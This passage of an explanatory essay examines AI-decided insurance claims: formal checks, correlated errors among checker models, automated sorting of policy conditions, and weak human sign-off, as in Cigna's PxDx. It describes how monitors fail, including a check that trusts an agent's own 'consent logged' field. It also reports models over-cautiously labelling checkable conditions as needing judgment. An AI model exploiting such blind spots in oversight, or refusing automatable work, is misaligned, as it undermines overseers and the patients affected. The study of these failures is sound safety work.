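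The last sentence gives an error rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. This is the share of approved cases that were wrong. *Can You Check That?* (2026) uses the same measure for software that translates instructions into settings for computer networks, and reports that 5.6% of the translations that passed the checks were wrong, the same rate as in Amazon's main test. An insurer that also checks denials would need a separate figure for them, because the rate of wrong approvals doesn't measure how often denials are wrong.

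A stronger certificate would need better evidence about the translation. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, distinguishes conformance, which means satisfying a formal version of a requirement, from fidelity, which means that the formal version matches the original words. Although a solver can decide conformance, no procedure can decide fidelity. A single example can still show that a translation is wrong.

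Two people or models can translate the policy into logic independently, and a solver can then search for a case that the two versions treat differently. Suppose one translator writes "more than 42 days" and the other writes "at least 42 days". The solver would return the case of a patient with exactly 42 days of pain, and the insurer could decide which version is correct without reading any logic. The insurer would also learn of a possible misreading before it harmed a patient.

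The same tools can catch requirements that contradict each other. In one of Shashank's examples, a shop wants free shipping from $50 and also wants the total never to fall when a customer adds an item. These requirements conflict because a $49.99 basket costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50 basket costs $50. Three language models detected the conflict, resolved it in different ways, and wrote programs that passed all their own tests, but each program broke one of the shop's rules. A solver can also find a rule whose conditions can never all be true, and any proof about the effects of such a rule is worthless.

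Agreement between translators still doesn't prove that a translation is faithful. Across ten programming tasks, Shashank's method wrongly certified 3 of 33 violations. All three errors came from one task, in which both formal translations and all three models had read an ambiguous phrase the same way. *FOL-Proof* (2026) instead derives possible readings of a sentence from a formal grammar. It certifies a translation only if the translation is logically equivalent to one of those readings, and it can abstain. This guarantee assumes that a person would accept every reading the grammar produces. Because matching any one reading is enough, the method could not determine which of several legitimate readings the insurer should adopt.

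For a checkable condition such as how long the pain lasted, the insurer could eventually justify a strong certificate. Experts would compare each encoded rule with the policy, and a solver would compare two independent versions of the rules and test the properties the experts had specified. Reviewers would measure how often the model extracts the wrong date from real files, and any letter with untranslated text about the claim would go to an officer. If the experts had settled every rule correctly and the extracted facts still matched the files 97% of the time, the chain in the earlier example would be 97% reliable, so further effort should go into reading the files more accurately.

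Medical necessity is different because the logic represents it only as a variable, N, which is either true or false. A solver can prove that the rules use N correctly, but the proof would be the same whether the value came from a careful clinician, a language model or a coin toss. To defend that part of the verdict, the insurer would need evidence about how well the clinician or the model judges necessity.

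## Can one model check another?

A solver cannot judge whether a scan is medically necessary, but a second language model can give an opinion. The insurer could have it read the patient's file and the first model's letter, then accept or reject the verdict. A model could also sort the policy's conditions beforehand into those that code can settle and those that need judgment. In both jobs, another model helps only if it is right in cases that the first one gets wrong.

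### Shared errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faulty letters. If their errors are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of faulty letters get past both. But if the second checker misses 80% of the faulty letters that get past the first, 10% × 80% = 8% get past both. Testing the second checker on its own would not reveal this problem, because it would still catch 90% of faulty letters.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) shows mathematically that adding more checkers of the same kind helps less and less. Let α be the probability that a checker accepts a particular wrong verdict, which is low for an obvious mistake and high for a subtle one. If k checkers must all accept a verdict before it takes effect, the share of wrong verdicts that get through is the average of αᵏ over all wrong verdicts. Someone who assumed the checkers' errors were independent would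 average α first and then raise the result to the power k, which gives a smaller number. The two numbers differ because mistakes that pass the early checks are more likely than others to pass the later ones.

In Han's example, half of the original verdicts are wrong and each checker accepts 30% of the wrong ones. If the checkers were independent, 0.24% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong after five checks. With a correlation of 0.3 between the checkers, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. If no checker of this kind ever catches certain mistakes, those mistakes will remain however many checks are added.

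Han's figures come from a model of the problem, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

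n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The majority vote was right in 72.0% of cases and the best single model in 71.8%.

The three pairs of models with the most similar errors each came from two different companies, so mixing companies did not make the errors independent. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, and some of these errors may have been reasonable readings. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Newer models may not be more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

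### Confident mistakes

A decision gate can save money by sending only a cheap model's less confident cases to a stronger one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this arrangement with two cheap decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, on 5,003 judgments of essays, conversations and other texts that people had already rated.

The researchers took 84 of Jev's most confident errors and looked at how three language models had judged the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% of the verdicts would still have matched Jev's, because the language models often gave those ratings anyway. For the Decider, the language models repeated 86.5% of the confident errors, compared with an expected 48%.

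As a result, combining a cheap model with a language model added little accuracy. Even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, combinations starting with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, though they often cost less than half as much as the best language model. The danger for the insurer is that a wrong denial the cheap model makes with high confidence would not be sent to the second model, which might well have made the same error.

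Some of the shared errors may not be errors. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several human raters, 62 were on texts the raters had disagreed about. The models could have been applying a defensible standard that differed from the raters' average. That would make the models look more accurate, but their agreement would be no more independent.

### Proposed and authorised verdicts

A second model can also fail by settling a question it should leave open. Suppose the scan file contains a physiotherapist's record of six sessions and a letter from the same clinic stating that the patient never attended. The model should report the conflict and have someone investigate.

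In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models factual claims along with evidence that researchers had already collected. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. On 150 claims labelled "conflicting", a panel of three models chose a side 18.7% of the time. Four newer models, each working alone, did so 21.3% to 48.0% of the time. These figures came from a prompt that strongly encouraged the "conflicting" answer and gave three examples of it. When the prompt only described the four answers, the newer models chose a side 59% to 64% of the time.

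In many of these cases, the models could recognise the conflict when Xu asked them, in a fresh conversation, only whether the evidence pointed both ways. The test worked reliably for two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Terra identified a conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. A second check can therefore be useful even with the same model, if the question is narrower than whether the verdict is right.

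Majority voting can hide a warning from one model. In 13 of 27 cases where the panel wrongly chose a side, one of the three models had not chosen a side, but the other two outvoted it. Letting any single "conflicting" vote block a verdict reduced the panel's error rate on conflicting claims from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it also reduced the share of one-sided claims that the panel decided correctly from 78% to 67%.

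More broadly, Xu proposes separating proposed verdicts from authorised ones, where "authorised" means only that the software permits their release. The model proposes a verdict, and a separate program determines whether the system may release it. This resembles the "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose" design of Handschuh and colleagues, but Xu's program also checks whether the evidence justifies any verdict. For the scan, the model might propose a denial, and the program would hold it if another check had found conflicting records. The case would then go to an officer with the proposal and the reason for holding it.

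The proposal makes sense, but Xu's own version did little to improve accuracy. It held back a verdict if a separate model found mixed evidence on an important part of the claim, or if the panel's confidence was too low. Of the verdicts it released, 20.0% were wrong, compared with 20.7% for a confidence threshold that released about as many. The difference could easily be due to chance.

All of these rates also depend on the benchmark's labels. When two people independently reviewed 20 claims, there was no claim that both considered conflicting, so people have not confirmed any of the rates Xu reports. The insurer would need its own definition of a conflict, with examples, before it could test whether a model can find one.

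### Sorting the conditions

Before a system checks a condition, something must determine whether code can settle it. Rhodes calls the ability to make this distinction self-decidability and tested whether language models have it. The study used 832 conditions from six collections, including instructions with an obvious answer, the EU AI Act, guidance from FINRA (which oversees American brokers), and the operating rules of an AI agent that handles credit. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 labelled every condition as checkable by code or needing judgment. Repeating this with several versions of the instructions and wording produced about 22,000 labels.

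Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Of 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and FINRA, GPT-4o labeled 41 checkable and Llama labeled 145, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. They gave the same label to 123 conditions, or 53%. Given how often each model used each label, they would agree on 42% by chance, so kappa is (0.53 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.2. Across all pairs of models, kappa was between 0.20 and 0.50 on this regulatory text, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 on the obvious cases.

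The low figures mostly reflect a difference in how strict the models were. Llama accepted nearly every condition that GPT-4o labeled checkable, but it also accepted many that GPT-4o rejected. The table shows how often each model made each kind of mistake.

| Model | Judgment conditions called checkable, regulatory text | Checkable conditions called judgment, regulatory text | Judgment conditions called checkable, credit agent's rules |
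|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |

On regulatory text, GPT-4o and Opus leaned towards caution, while Llama and Sonnet leaned towards automation. On the credit agent's rules, all four were more willing to automate judgment conditions, and GPT-4o went from the most cautious model to the least. An insurer therefore couldn't pick a cautious model based on its record with another set of rules.

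Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules misled the models because the rules look easy to check with code. One rule forbids the agent from setting the "customer_consent_logged" field to true without the customer's explicit consent. Code can easily read the field, but the agent fills it in, so a check based on it would rely on the agent's own report of whether it had obeyed the rule.

More detailed instructions reduced the disagreement but didn't make the labels reliable. With a decision procedure and worked examples, the models disagreed on 34% of the EU AI Act conditions, down from 65%. But of the 71 regulatory conditions on which they newly agreed, they labelled only 58% correctly. Labelling all 71 as checkable would have been correct for 75%.

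### Testing the check itself

The simplest remedy is to automate a condition only if all four models classify it as checkable. On regulatory text, 97% of the conditions that passed this test were actually checkable, but only 21% of the checkable conditions passed. On the credit agent's rules, where the models made the same mistakes, only 83% of the conditions that passed were checkable.

Rhodes also had a model write a code check for each of 173 conditions from the EU AI Act, and measured how often the check gave the same answer as another language model, which served as a reference judge. Agreement on new cases rose from 30% in the group of conditions with the lowest initial agreement to 77% in the group with the highest. If agreement indicated that a condition is checkable, the share of checkable conditions should have risen too. Rhodes reports shares of 56%, 75%, 63%, 62% and 79%, and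 concludes that the share did not change.

The last of those figures looks like an exception because it includes conditions on which the judge's answers never varied. The strictest version of the test accepted 43 conditions, of which 79% were checkable. For 16 of the 43, the judge had given the same answer in every case, so a check could match it without examining anything. All 16 happened to be checkable. Of the other 27, 67% were checkable, compared with 62% of all the conditions on which the judge's answers varied. The scan case shows the reason for the failure. Code that searches for the words "medically necessary" might give the same answer as a language model swayed by those words, although neither has assessed the patient's need.

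Rhodes's proposed remedy, COVER, stops asking models whether a condition is checkable and tests the code instead. Agreement among the models determines which conditions to try first. A model then writes a check, which must pass four tests:

- It must do more than hand the original question back to a model.
- It must read only facts that the system under supervision cannot write.
- Its result must change when somebody changes a relevant fact.
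- Its result must stay the same when somebody merely rewords the record.

If a check fails any of these tests, the condition goes to a judge. On the credit agent's 73 rules, COVER automated 20, of which 3 needed judgment. Unanimous agreement alone automated 41, of which 7 needed judgment. COVER made fewer mistakes, but it automated about half as many rules, and 85% of its choices were correct, compared with 83% for unanimous agreement. Choosing 20 of the 41 at random would have left 3.4 mistakes on average, so most of the reduction in mistakes could come simply from automating fewer rules. COVER also can't detect when a check covers only part of a condition. In one case, the code tested only one of an obligation's three parts.

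This evidence has several weaknesses. A language model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text, so the error rates there compare the models with another model. Kappa does not depend on those labels. When a person labelled 53 whole FINRA rules, kappa was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, but this time all the models erred towards caution. The results for the credit agent rest on only 24 judgment conditions, 20 of which combined judgment with something code could check. The four models are also old. A small reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse on the agent's rules, but that is little evidence about today's best models.

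Even a good sorter would make many mistakes on long rules. If a model sorts each condition correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, the probability that it sorts all ten conditions of a rule correctly is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To sort 95% of such rules without a mistake, it would need to be right about 99.5% of the time on each condition. If its errors tended to fall in the same rules, more rules would have none. An insurer can avoid much of this risk by having people sort the conditions once, when it writes or changes the policy. That would be much harder for a firm whose agents must follow thousands of rules written by others.

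### What a second model can catch

A second model can still catch some mistakes even when its errors are correlated with the first model's, and it can be very cheap. In the comparison of rubric judges, Jev made about 5,000 judgments for 6.3 cents. Demir used a second model to confirm legal citations, which roughly halved the wrong ones but led to more needless reviews.

Second models do best with specific questions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a long piece of AI-generated work met a stated requirement. On research reports, the best model scored 94.7 out of 100 and human annotators scored 94.5. On records of coding work, which were about seven times as long, the best model scored 89.4 and the humans 90.5. The researchers had removed requirements that called for subjective preference,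 so the results support asking a second model whether the file contains a record of completed physiotherapy, but not asking it whether the scan is necessary.

Using a different kind of model as the checker also helps. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and measured how much more accurate a model's answers became when another model filtered them. Models from a different family improved accuracy more than the original model did by checking itself, and the benefit shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

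Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of reviews on code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. Independent reviews with the same individual success rates would have found about 64%, so the two models still tended to miss the same errors. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using a better reviewer. Song also excluded some reviews because of doubts about the records, and used an unaudited program to determine which findings were correct.

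### How independent is independent enough?

The most useful measure for the insurer is the share of the first model's wrong verdicts that the second model accepts. Suppose the first model decides 1,000 claims and gets 80 wrong, as in the earlier example. The second model accepts 95% of the 920 right verdicts, or 874, and any verdict it rejects goes to an officer. If it also accepts 10% of the wrong verdicts, the insurer releases 8 mistakes among 882 decisions, an error rate of 0.9%. If it accepts 80% of them, the insurer releases 64 mistakes among 938 decisions, or 6.8%, barely better than the original 8%.

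An insurer willing to accept an error rate of 2% could release at most 17 of the first model's 80 mistakes, so the second model would have to catch at least 79% of them. It could do this even if the two models' errors were not fully independent.

The test must use mistakes that the first model actually made. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Planted mistakes could therefore make a checker look better than it is. The independent reviewers' random sample would also have to include claims the two models agreed on, because checking only disagreements would miss the errors they share.

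At an error rate of 8%, the reviewers would need to decide about 1,250 claims to find 100 mistakes. If the second model had accepted 10 of those mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from about 5% to 17%, and even 17% is low enough to meet the 2% target. As with formal checks, the insurer would need separate figures for approvals and denials.

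## Does human sign-off restore control?

Most of the safeguards described so far ultimately rely on a person. Claims go to an officer when the probability is low, a fact is unknown or two models disagree, and several American states now require a clinician to make or approve certain denials. Their involvement restores control only if they would notice a wrong verdict and stop it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the job the policies give them. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the overseer as the safeguard. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish describes how the nearest human operator can end up absorbing the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology as a car's crumple zone protects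 the driver.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the insurer's model drafts a denial of the spinal scan because it found no physiotherapy record, but the record is on page 40 of the file. To catch the mistake, an officer needs the file itself rather than the model's summary, time to read it, and enough knowledge to recognise the record the policy requires. The officer also needs to be able to change the decision without losing pay or standing. If any of these conditions is missing, the sign-off may be a formality.

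Time is often the first thing human reviewers lack. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles in which the creditor asks to win because the debtor never responded. The court's attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each case. The files average 55 pages, which leaves 4.4 seconds a page. Research assistants applying detailed guidelines took 14.1 minutes per case.

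An audit of 188 judgments the court granted found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, and 10% should have been for a smaller amount. No model drafted these judgments. A person with four minutes to review a creditor's paperwork is a weak check on it, and would probably be a weak check on a model's paperwork too.

### Wrong advice followed and right advice ignored

The machine's answer may sway even a reviewer who has enough time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40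 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The table compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so part of the gap comes from right advice helping. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals that did include a comparison with no advice. Right advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been without any.

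That review also reports that people defer more when a machine's output is hard to check. The insurer's officers would therefore be most likely to defer on medical necessity, where the formal checks are also weakest. Explanations don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. A language model's fluent letter might make the problem worse, though *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

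Reviewers also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to a language model, worked through written cases. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access were consulting a chatbot rather than reviewing a finished recommendation, and some may never have asked the question that would have produced the better answer. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a person with a model will always outperform the model alone.

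Other trials are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. They usually spotted them and made fewer errors overall with the model than without it. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbot was accurate.

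Worledge and colleagues tested an assistant designed to make its recommendations easy to check. For each legal requirement, it gives a recommendation and highlights the supporting passage in the original court filing. In a controlled study, law students who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those who did not, and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that meant searching many pages. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people rely less on wrong advice when an explanation points to evidence they can check than when it only describes the machine's reasoning.

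The 66 students had more time than the court's attorneys do, so the benefit in a real court could be larger or smaller. An average gain can also include cases in which the assistant misled students. But the design suits the insurer's file. A quoted referral lets the officer see at once that it is only a referral, without having to trust the claim "no physiotherapy record" or read the whole file.

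### 1.2 seconds a claim

People can sign off on decisions without reviewing the cases. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), a system used by the health insurer Cigna. A program flagged claims that didn't match Cigna's list of accepted tests and treatments for each illness, and the company's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

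Cigna's doctors were competent to review these claims, but they lacked the file and the time. Each month they received a scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared, and one doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

The reason was financial. Former executives said that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim, so proper review would probably have cost more than it saved. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient, himself a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test and had to pursue the case for seven months before an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary.

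Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said the system, PxDx, was meant to speed up payment. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company says that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". It was certainly not a language model, and ProPublica describes it as a matching list, which is much closer to a rule engine.

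Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case proceed. The judge relied on Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). But InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that, after Cigna produced an affidavit from one of its medical officers, three plaintiffs could not pursue the claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients usually cannot tell which process produced a denial.

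The case was still pending in late August 2026. One plaintiff withdrew that month, but the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) left the other two plaintiffs' claims in place. The parties proposed a March 2027 deadline for finishing arguments over whether those two can represent other patients. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The case against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns pressure on reviewers more than speed. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. This was not a language model either. The patients' lawyers say that UnitedHealth used the program's estimates in place of doctors' judgment to cut off coverage. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Optum, another UnitedHealth subsidiary,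 calls it a guide for planning care, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

A program used as a guide can still control the result if staff are penalized for departing from it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation by the health publication STAT, which reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. If the goal applied to each patient, staff who overruled the algorithm to add one day to a 20-day projection would miss it.

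The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) explains that the surviving claims concern UnitedHealth's promise in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations, and on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors. The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the allegation, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

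In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) found a "90% error rate" circulating online in September. The complaint's figure refers to denials that were reversed after an appeal. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't show how often denials are wrong overall.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), their lawyers argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they had paid for a review by people and did not get one, a theory that would apply even to members whose claims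 UnitedHealth decided correctly.

### Laws on who may deny

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that determination, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software may still approve care, so the law requires human review where a mistake harms the patient most.

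Other states have followed. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, counts four more in its latest review. Georgia's SB 444, which takes effect in January 2027, lets insurers use AI in decision-making. However, an AI system may not issue a denial until a qualified person has reviewed the case with a clinical peer involved, and the system may not override the peer's judgment.

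These laws specify who must decide, but leave much of how thorough the review is up to the insurer. SB 1120 specifies what the doctor must consider but sets no minimum review time or limit on how many denials one doctor may sign. It also doesn't stop the doctor from seeing the machine's recommendation before reviewing the case. Georgia does not require insurers to tell patients that they used AI, so a patient there could face the same difficulty as the three Cigna plaintiffs. SB 1120's ban concerns medical necessity, so insurers and patients may disagree about whether it covers a denial for a missing document.

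Many states already required a doctor to review denials when Cigna's doctors were signing 50 of them in ten seconds. California's rules required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. The newer laws make the duty clearer, but to enforce it, a regulator still has to find out what happens between the draft and the signature.

The public wants a person involved. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, conducted in June and published at the end of October. Only 5% would accept AI deciding insurance claims without human review, and 46% wanted it to play no part in those decisions. For translation, where mistakes seem less threatening, 26% would accept AI alone and another 52% would accept it with a final human review. People who ask for a final review presumably expect someone to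 read the file, which the human step at the end of PxDx did not guarantee.

### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association, which runs private hearings for parties who want to avoid court, has tried to build review into AI arbitration. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can correct its account of their case. It then drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary, and signs it.

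This arrangement gives the reviewer more of what they need than Cigna's did. The arbitrator has the documents, knows the field and has full power to rewrite the award. The most useful step may come before the arbitrator sees anything, because it involves the people who know the facts best and have the strongest reason to object to a mistake. Before anyone decided the claim, the insurer could do the same by sending the patient a list of the facts the model had found. A patient who read "no physiotherapy record" could then point to the record on page 40.

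However, the arbitrator still reads a finished draft and may be inclined to accept it. Finding out whether arbitrators correct bad drafts would require figures on how often they change the outcome and whether the changes are improvements. Faster or cheaper awards would not show this. Careful review is also easier in construction disputes decided on documents, because each side has chosen the procedure and has money at stake. An insurer, by contrast, has thousands of small claims and saves money on many of its mistakes.

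### Measuring whether review is real

Defenders of human sign-off can reply that Cigna's failure was a failure of management, and that an insurer can measure review and improve it. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of drafts that reviewers change. A low rate can prove that review is failing if the insurer also knows how often the model is wrong, because reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of drafts they change:

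share of errors caught ≤ override rate / model's error rate

If the model is wrong in 8% of claims and officers change 1% of its drafts, they correct at most one in eight of its errors.

A higher override rate does not by itself show that human review reduces errors. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 drafts, 80 of them wrong, and each changes 66, an override rate of 6.6%. The first corrects 48 wrong verdicts and spoils 18 right ones, which leaves 80 − 48 + 18 = 50 errors, a reduction of more than a third. The second picks drafts at random, correcting about 5 and spoiling about 61, which leaves about 136 errors, an increase of 70%.

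The insurer can tell these officers apart by planting errors. It would add drafts it knows to be wrong to the ordinary queue and count how many each officer catches, with a safeguard to stop any missed ones from reaching patients. It would also add drafts it knows to be right and count how many each officer spoils. As in a test of a second model, the planted errors should be copies of mistakes the first model has made. Officers should not be able to tell which drafts are tests.

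The insurer can then work out how many errors the officers must catch. To cut errors from 80 per thousand to 20, officers who wrongly change 1% of the 920 right verdicts, or about 9, would have to catch 69 of the 80 wrong ones, or 86%. If they caught 86 of 100 planted errors in a test, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 78% to 91%, so the insurer would need a larger test to be sure of the rate. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were right in only 45.5% of cases when the advice was wrong. Their task was different, but their result suggests that the insurer should not assume its officers would catch 86% without testing them.

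Another way to improve review is to have officers decide before they see the machine's answer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, lists several studies of anchoring, in which judges' decisions shift towards a figure they have already seen. An officer who has already written "approve" must at least notice the disagreement when the draft is a denial. This gives up most of the time the machine saves, so the insurer might do it for every denial of medical necessity and for a random sample of everything else.

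The sample would also measure automation bias. Suppose officers disagree with the model on 15% of claims when they decide first, but on only 3% when they see its draft first. The draft has changed their minds, or stopped them from checking, in about 12% of claims. Independent reviewers could determine how often it moved them towards the right answer. If it nearly always did, the officers were learning from the model, but if it often moved them towards the wrong one, their sign-off was adding little control.

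Time spent on each claim is useful mainly for detecting failure. An average of 1.2 seconds shows that nobody read the file, but officers could average ten minutes and still read poorly. Appeals are also a poor measure when only one patient in twenty is expected to appeal. Showing that sign-off works requires measuring what share of the model's errors officers catch and what share of its correct verdicts they wrongly overturn, separately for approvals and denials, under normal workload and pay rules.

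The insurer would need to repeat the test after launch. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a mathematical model that assumes, but does not show, that judges follow recommendations more readily as they see them in a larger share of their cases. If this assumption is right, officers who catch most errors in a pilot, where only a few files include a draft, will catch fewer once every file includes one.

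## Who or what holds the authority behind a checked verdict?

An officer who signs a model's denial of the spinal scan without reading the file makes the denial binding but has no part in choosing it. Whether the denial is "the officer's decision" depends on what the phrase means. Legal authority is the power, granted by law, to make a binding decision. Epistemic authority is being reliable enough on a question that others have reason to defer to one's answer. A newly appointed judge can have full legal authority over a tax appeal but little epistemic authority about tax, while a retired tax specialist can have epistemic authority without legal authority. People also use "authority" more loosely for whatever caused the outcome, which can be tested by changing one contributor's answer, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

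### The spinal scan under four designs

| Design | Who has the legal power | Whose answer deserves deference | What determined the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | The insurer | The model, if tests on real files show that it is reliable | The model |
| Formal wrapper | The insurer | The solver, on whether the letter follows from the encoded rules; the model on everything else, if tests support it | The model, wherever the opposite letter would also have passed |
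| Human sign-off | The insurer, through its officer | The officer, if tests show that officers catch the model's errors | The officer, if they would have changed a wrong draft; otherwise the model |
| Rules that decide | The insurer, which adopted the rules | The model on reading, at its measured error rate; a clinician on necessity | The rules, the admitted facts and the clinician's answer |

The insurer keeps the legal power throughout, because the policy is a contract with the insurer and software cannot be a party to it. Some laws restrict how the insurer may use that power. In California, for example, SB 1120 would stop the insurer from letting a model on its own deny the scan as medically unnecessary.

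A formal check does not assess medical necessity, so it would pass a letter that approves a scan as necessary and also one that denies it as unnecessary. The insurer can measure how often this happens by writing the opposite letter for each claim, with the same dates and documents, and running it through the same check. Suppose the check would pass only one verdict for 600 of 1,000 claims and either verdict for the other 400. Then the rules determined the verdict in 600 claims and the model determined it in 400, although all 1,000 letters have the same certificate.

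### What the insurer could point to

If the patient appeals, the insurer has to point to something that supports the denial. Software testers have a similar problem with test oracles, the parts of tests that decide whether a program's output is correct. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes the oracle or acts as one. They sorted the oracles by source of authority, meaning what one would cite to defend a pass or a fail, and treated this separately from the mechanism that computes the result. For example, two tests that require a program to report that 1900 was not a leap year may look identical, even though one encodes the written rule and the other only what a model learned in training.

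| Source of authority | Studies that mainly use it | Equivalent for the scan |
|---|---|---|
| A written specification | 35 | The wording of the policy |
| The program's current behaviour | 17 | What the insurer already pays for |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | The model's sense of which scans are necessary |
| Criteria a person supplies | 7 | A clinician's opinion on this patient |
| A separate program | 5 | A verdict from another insurer's system |
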